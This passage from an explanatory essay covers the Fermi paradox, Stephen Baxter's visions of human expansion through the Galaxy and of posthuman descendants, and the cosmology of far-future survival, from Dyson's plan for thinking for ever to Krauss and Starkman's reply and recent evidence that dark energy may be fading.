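Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, maintains that the correct answer to the paradox must tell us something about humanity's future. If life rarely starts or rarely becomes intelligent, we have already passed the difficult step. If civilisations are common but none of them spreads, something stops them, and we have little reason to expect to be an exception. An empty Galaxy would therefore be a better sign for human settlement of space than one full of civilisations that never left home.

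Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The 'Sustainability Solution' to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that limits to growth may stop alien civilisations from spreading through the Galaxy. A civilisation that expanded quickly would exhaust its resources and collapse, while one that lasted would grow too slowly for us to have noticed it. To explain completely why we see no sign of aliens, this would have to be true of practically every civilisation, because a single exception could fill the Galaxy.

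Baxter came to the paradox through fiction. In an essay on his official website about the roots of Manifold, he says that he drafted a story in 1987 about aliens who beamed themselves around the Galaxy by teleport. He later began to wonder why nobody had invented anything faster. In *Space*, the answer is that some catastrophe regularly knocks every civilisation back to "pond life". In *Time*, we are alone, and in *Origin*, the aliens are there but hiding.

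### Does being alone give us a right?

The best argument for the right to inherit everything, which Baxter considers, is that taking an empty Galaxy would wrong nobody. One could also argue that if minds exist only on Earth, letting them die out would be the greatest possible loss, so settling space would be closer to a duty than a right.

But intelligent life could still evolve elsewhere. It took about four and a half billion years to arise on Earth, so settlers who crossed the Galaxy in 20 million years would reach nearly every planet long before any intelligent life appeared there. They would take unowned land, and with it any later civilisation's chance to have a home of its own. Simpler life might have some claim too. Baxter has written that he hopes people will treat anything alive on Titan with respect, "whether our cousins or not".

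The evidence that we are alone is also too weak to support the argument. Baxter himself told Palmer that his gut feeling was that a universe with no other minds would be absurd. He thought we could be fairly sure that no civilisation like ours existed on this side of the Galaxy's core, and concluded that any others must be very strange, perhaps with goals quite unlike ours.

In *The Planetarium Hypothesis*, a technical paper published in the same year as *Deep Future*, Baxter (2001) proposed that the universe may look empty because we live in a simulation designed to make it look that way. From the energy required, he estimated that a culture commanding the power of a whole galaxy could perfectly simulate a world containing our present civilisation. He also estimated that no conceivable machine could perfectly simulate a connected human culture once it spanned about 100 light years.

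Unlike most ideas of this kind, the planetarium hypothesis suggests a test. At the pace used above, settlers moving outwards in all directions would span 100 light years after five hops, or 10,000 years. If nothing odd happened, they could rule out a perfect simulation, but not one that used less computing power by filling in details only where somebody was looking.

### Expansion without a purpose

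In his paper "A Human Galaxy" (2005), which Centauri Dreams summarises, Baxter asks what could keep people moving outwards for so long. He assumes that ships must obey known physics and that life elsewhere is probably not intelligent. He estimates that humans would spread throughout the Galaxy in perhaps a million years if their ships travelled at 10 per cent of the speed of light and the frontier advanced at half that speed.

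Baxter divides the expansion into three timescales. For a few centuries people can pursue a conscious plan, as the founders of the United States did, and a 100-year mission to Alpha Centauri falls within that range. Over thousands of years, something more like a shared dream holds a project together. His example is Rome, and he imagines people building starships as they once built cathedrals. The longest timescale is "genetic time", when settlers move from star to star much as animals move into new territory. They might maintain their ships as unthinkingly as a bird builds a nest, and it would no longer make sense to ask what the expansion was for.

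Natural selection could plausibly concentrate any inherited restlessness at the frontier, because the people there are always the descendants of those who moved on. Biologists have seen something similar in Australia's cane toads, which have evolved longer legs at the edge of their spreading range. An urge to leave is not enough for starships, which also need engineers and a wealthy society. Baxter says that "it will only take a few refugees" to keep the expansion going. Many of North America's important settlers moved for ideological reasons, as he notes, but they crossed the Atlantic in ships that merchants already owned.

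If Baxter is right about genetic time, the descendants might last for millions of years but lose the curiosity that made people want to explore. He imagined a Galaxy full of starship builders who have no idea why they are building, which is somewhat at odds with his hope that NASA would send poets and artists to the Moon.

### Squid, gods and survival

The settlers would not stay human for long. Baxter told Vector that three million years is too short for evolution to turn a cormorant into a penguin, but that sixty million can turn "a squirrelly thing" into an elephant or a whale. A 20-million-year crossing falls between the two. Colonies a thousand years' travel apart would rarely exchange genes, so they would diverge from each other as well as from us. Genetic engineering could make this much faster.

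Such a change would amount to human extinction, even if nobody died early or unhappily. Whether it would also be a loss depends on what we want to survive. A parent may care mainly about having descendants. Someone else may care that people still remember Shakespeare, or that minds capable of friendship and curiosity still exist. Over the next few generations these usually survive together, but over millions of years any of them could easily survive without the others.

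The space-faring squid in the publisher's copy are a good test because they owe their intelligence to human engineering but have no human ancestors. In *Time*, according to *Stephen Baxter: Manifold* (2020), a marine scientist trains genetically enhanced squid to fly Malenfant's asteroid-mining ships. They reach Cruithne, an asteroid that shares Earth's orbit around the Sun, and Langford's review mentions the expanding colony of intelligent squid there. If people died out and the squid went on to fill the solar system, humanity's successors would not be its biological descendants.

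Descent alone seems a poor test of survival. Suppose the squid kept our science, history and music, while another colony, descended from us by birth, evolved into contented animals that remembered nothing. Many people would feel that the squid had preserved more of what mattered. Shared memory and values are a better test, though they come in degrees, and so does survival on this view. The test would also have to be very loose to include the minds made of cold plasma that some physicists imagine after the stars have gone.

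Baxter told Vector that it was "maybe a cold consolation" for people facing extinction to know that their descendants would become godlike, but "a consolation nonetheless". The consolation must come from thinking that the descendants would carry on something we value, not from their powers, since a godlike being could be cruel or care nothing for the past. It would be cold because the people facing extinction would still die and could not know whether their descendants would value the same things.

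## Surviving the end of the stars

An online reviewer describes the last chapters of *Deep Future* as moving from star-makers to black hole miners to a humanity of cold plasma. Baxter had already used a similar sequence in his novel *Time*. According to Langford, the novel shows people harnessing stars and then galaxies, manipulating black holes once everything else is dark, and finally living as information, "expanding on Freeman Dyson's most daring scenarios". Dyson, a physicist, argued in 1979 that life could go on thinking for ever in a universe that was running down. That argument is the best support for the hope in the last chapters of *Deep Future*, and its most serious problem is the 1998 discovery that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

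### The timetable

The Sun brightens by about a tenth every billion years, and in about a billion years it will probably dry out Earth's oceans. Several billion years later it will swell into a red giant. Adams and Laughlin (1997), in *A Dying Universe*, thought Earth might escape, because the Sun will lose so much gas that the planets' orbits will widen. Otherwise, friction with the Sun's outer layers will destroy Earth in about 50 years. Later calculations by other astronomers make this outcome more likely. In 2001 Adams and Laughlin, with Don Korycansky, suggested that our descendants could move Earth outwards by steering asteroids past it every few thousand years.

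Small stars burn their fuel slowly, so one with a tenth of the Sun's mass shines for about 10^13 years (1 followed by 13 zeros), a thousand times as long as the Sun. The later dates below are very rough.

| Years from now | Event |
|---|---|
| 10^9 | The brighter Sun dries out Earth |
| 7 × 10^9 | The Sun is a red giant |
| 10^14 | Ordinary star formation ends and the last small stars fade |
| 10^19 | Most dead stars have drifted out of the Galaxy |
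| 10^37 | Protons decay, if they decay at all |
| 10^65 to 10^67 | Black holes of the Sun's mass evaporate |
| 10^98 to 10^100 | Black holes as massive as a galaxy evaporate |

A civilisation able to make stars would still have fuel after 10^14 years. Adams and Laughlin estimate that nearly half of the objects left by then will be brown dwarfs, balls of gas too small to have lit up, with almost all their hydrogen unused. Two that collide can make a small star, but in a galaxy like ours this would happen by chance only about once in 100 billion years. The civilisation could make stars whenever it wanted by steering brown dwarfs into each other. It could also divide large stars into small ones, which burn nearly all their hydrogen, whereas the Sun will burn only about a tenth of its supply before it swells.

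Proton decay has the least certain date in the table. Nobody has ever seen a proton decay, and experiments put its average life above 10^34 years. Adams and Laughlin used 10^37 years but allowed for anything up to 10^200. Once the protons have decayed, no solid objects will remain, including any computer that houses a mind. Apart from black holes, there will be only light, neutrinos and a very thin gas of electrons and their antimatter counterparts, positrons. This gas is a plasma because its particles are charged, so a humanity of cold plasma, if it still counted as humanity, would presumably consist of electrons and positrons.

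Even this material might not last. Adams and Laughlin report that in a universe whose expansion does not accelerate, most electrons and positrons would pair up after about 10^85 years into atoms larger than the universe we can see today. The two particles in each atom would spiral together and destroy each other over some 10^141 years.

### Mining black holes

A black hole gives off faint radiation, as Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974, and so loses mass. The standard formula gives a black hole of the Sun's mass a lifetime of about 10^67 years. Adams and Laughlin's looser estimate of 10^65 years allows for more kinds of particle in the radiation. The lifetime grows with the cube of the mass, so a black hole ten times as heavy lasts a thousand times as long.

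Over its life, a black hole of the Sun's mass turns all its mass into radiation, releasing more than a thousand times the energy the Sun will give out in ten billion years. But at that mass it radiates only about 10^-28 watts, so it would take about 2 × 10^30 such black holes to supply the 200 watts that Dyson allowed for one person. For roughly the next 300 billion years, they will absorb more energy from the warmer sky than they emit.

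Smaller black holes are much brighter, because the power they emit is inversely proportional to the square of their mass. A black hole of a billion tonnes would emit hundreds of megawatts for a trillion years or more. But miners could not make one by breaking up a larger black hole, because under the laws of gravity a black hole cannot split.

A black hole's spin can supply energy faster than its radiation can. A rotating black hole drags the space around it, and in 1969 the physicist Roger Penrose showed how to use this to extract energy. You drop an object into the region just outside the black hole and split it in two, so that one piece falls in against the rotation. The other piece can then fly out with more energy than the whole object had when it went in, and the black hole's spin slows slightly. Miners could take up to 29 per cent of a black hole's energy this way, as fast as their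 machinery allowed, before the spin ran out and left only the slow radiation.

### Dyson's plan for thinking for ever

The traditional expectation is that heat death follows the last black hole. In that state, no usable energy differences remain, so nothing can do work or think. The nineteenth-century version of heat death required the universe to settle at a single temperature, but Adams and Laughlin note that a universe that keeps expanding and cooling never does. Such a universe can still run out of ways to do work.

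Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, asked whether a society could make a fixed store of energy last for ever. He had to assume that consciousness depends on structure and not on any particular material, so that minds could move from flesh and blood to something that works in the cold, such as a cloud of charged dust grains. He admitted that he assumed this because he was "a philosophical optimist". If the assumption is false, life needs warmth and will eventually use up its fuel.

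1. A colder mind thinks more slowly, in proportion to its temperature T. At half the temperature a thought takes twice as long, though it feels the same to the thinker.
2. The power the mind uses falls as T². Halving T cuts the power to a quarter and doubles the length of each thought, so each thought costs half as much energy.
3. All that energy becomes waste heat, which the mind must radiate into space. The most that a given amount of matter can radiate falls faster, as T³, so below some temperature the mind makes heat faster than it can lose it. Dyson's figures for humanity and the matter in Earth's biosphere put that point at about 10^-21 K, or degrees above absolute zero. Slowing down is therefore not enough.
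4. The mind has to hibernate. It thinks for a while, then sleeps while its radiator goes on losing heat. If the fraction of time it spends awake falls in proportion to T, its average heat output also falls as T³ and the radiator can keep up.

Suppose that both T and the fraction of time awake fall as t^-0.4, where t is the age of the universe. The average rate of thought is proportional to their product, t^-0.8, and the average power to t^-1.2. If the mind starts at t = 1, the totals up to any later time are:

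Total thought = 5 × (t^0.2 − 1)

Total energy = 5 × (1 − t^-0.2)

The first total grows without limit, while the second never reaches 5.

| Age of the universe (start = 1) | Temperature and time awake, compared with the start | Total thought | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 1/100 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 10^10 | 1/10,000 | 495 | 4.95 |
| 10^15 | 1/1,000,000 | 4,995 | 4.995 |

In each total, 1 is the amount of thought or energy the mind would get through in one unit of time at its starting rate. A mind that started today, with the universe about 14 billion years old, could live for ever on the energy it would use in 70 billion years at that rate. Any exponent above 1/3 and up to 1/2 also allows endless life on a finite amount of energy. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as ours would need only about as much energy as the Sun gives out in eight hours.

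The plan has two physical requirements that later work called into question. Dyson assumed that protons last for ever, since otherwise the radiator and the energy store would fall apart. He also needed the sky to always stay colder than the mind, as it does in the universe he assumed, which expands for ever without accelerating.

### Krauss and Starkman's reply

Dark energy is whatever makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, a paper circulated in early 1999, Krauss and Starkman considered its simplest form, a constant energy in empty space. In that case we have a horizon about 18 billion light years away, and nothing beyond it can ever reach us. The horizon gives off radiation, much as a black hole does, at a temperature of about 2 × 10^-30 K. The leftover heat of the Big Bang will cool to that temperature in a little over a trillion years, while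 the smallest stars are still shining. The sky will then stop getting colder, and something close to the old heat death becomes possible again.

This ruins Dyson's plan, because the energy each thought needs is proportional to T. If T has a minimum, so does that energy, and a finite store can supply only a finite, though enormous, number of thoughts. Erasing one bit of memory, the basic irreversible step in computing, takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 2 × 10^-30 K that is about 2 × 10^-53 joules, so the Sun's mass, turned entirely into energy, would be enough for some 10^100 erasures. Dyson put a moment of human awareness at 10^23 bits, which would make this enough for more than 10^67 human lifetimes. At that temperature, a thought that takes us one second would take about 5 × 10^24 years.

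Krauss and Starkman thought the plan would fail even without accelerating expansion. A sleeping mind needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will sooner or later break while nobody is awake to mend it. They also considered computers that save energy by never erasing anything. A civilisation with a finite amount of matter has a finite memory, so such a computer would eventually run out of room for new thoughts and could only repeat old ones, which they did not consider life.

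Baxter's novel *Time* depicts the same outcome. According to *Stephen Baxter: Manifold*, the last humans live in a "lossless computing substrate" that lets their minds continue but offers nothing new once it has run through every possible state.

*The Beginning and the End* (2013) records Dyson's answer that life might be analogue instead of digital. A digital mind has a fixed number of distinct states, but an analogue one stores information in quantities that vary smoothly, so that limit does not obviously apply to it. This is a reasonable reply to the argument about memory, but it does not address the problem of the lowest temperature. By 2004 Dyson accepted that his plan would not work if the expansion of the universe kept accelerating.

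It is unclear whether *Deep Future* accounts for the accelerating expansion of the universe. Astronomers announced the acceleration almost three years before the book came out, but the publisher's descriptions do not mention it. The cold plasma in the last stage fits better with the older picture of expansion without acceleration. Acceleration would pull the plasma's electrons and positrons apart until each was alone inside its own horizon, so they could no longer form a system capable of thought.

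### Is dark energy fading?

Dark energy may not stay constant, and the limit that Krauss and Starkman found depends on it doing so. According to *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009), the possible models lead to very different futures, and life eventually dies out in most of them.

The best-known evidence that dark energy is changing comes from DESI, an instrument on a telescope in Arizona that is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Its first three years of data, which the team presented in March 2025, suggest that the expansion is still accelerating but that dark energy is getting weaker. According to Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026), the team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, is convinced by the result. George Efstathiou, a cosmologist at Cambridge, thinks the team has misinterpreted it, and he is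 surer of this than the team is that the result is not a fluke.

The signal that dark energy is changing appears when researchers combine DESI's map with other measurements. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a 2026 result has moved part of the evidence back towards a constant. But Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, describes a new catalogue of exploding stars that also points to a change. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of another galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard theory either. A team at Yonsei University in Seoul made the more radical claim that the expansion is not accelerating at all, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) calls this a false alarm. Fading dark energy is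 a serious possibility but far from established.

If dark energy is fading, the lowest temperature will fall too, in proportion to the square root of the dark energy's density. A hundredfold drop in density would make the sky ten times colder, and each thought would need a tenth of the energy. If the density kept falling towards zero, there might be no lowest temperature. In the simplest models, the horizon's temperature falls as 1/t, faster than the t^-0.4 in the example, so the sky would stay colder than Dyson's sleepers. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* also finds that some kinds of fading dark energy would allow life to continue indefinitely. The sleepers would still need a reliable alarm clock and somewhere to store new memories.

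Dark energy could also fade so far that it turned into an attraction. The expansion would then stop and the universe would collapse. In one model that the physicist Henry Tye and two colleagues fitted to recent data, the collapse happens about 20 billion years from now, when most of today's small stars will have hardly aged. Dyson could see no escape from being "fried" in a collapsing universe, though he wondered whether a civilisation might find a way to break it open first.

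No survey could confirm the hopeful case, because DESI's galaxies cover only about the past 11 billion years and Dyson's plan has to work for ever. Adams and Laughlin calculated that a constant energy of empty space 10^-40 times as dense as today's matter would still dominate the expansion after about 10^30 years. That is far too little for any telescope to detect, but enough to stop the sky from cooling and limit the number of thoughts.
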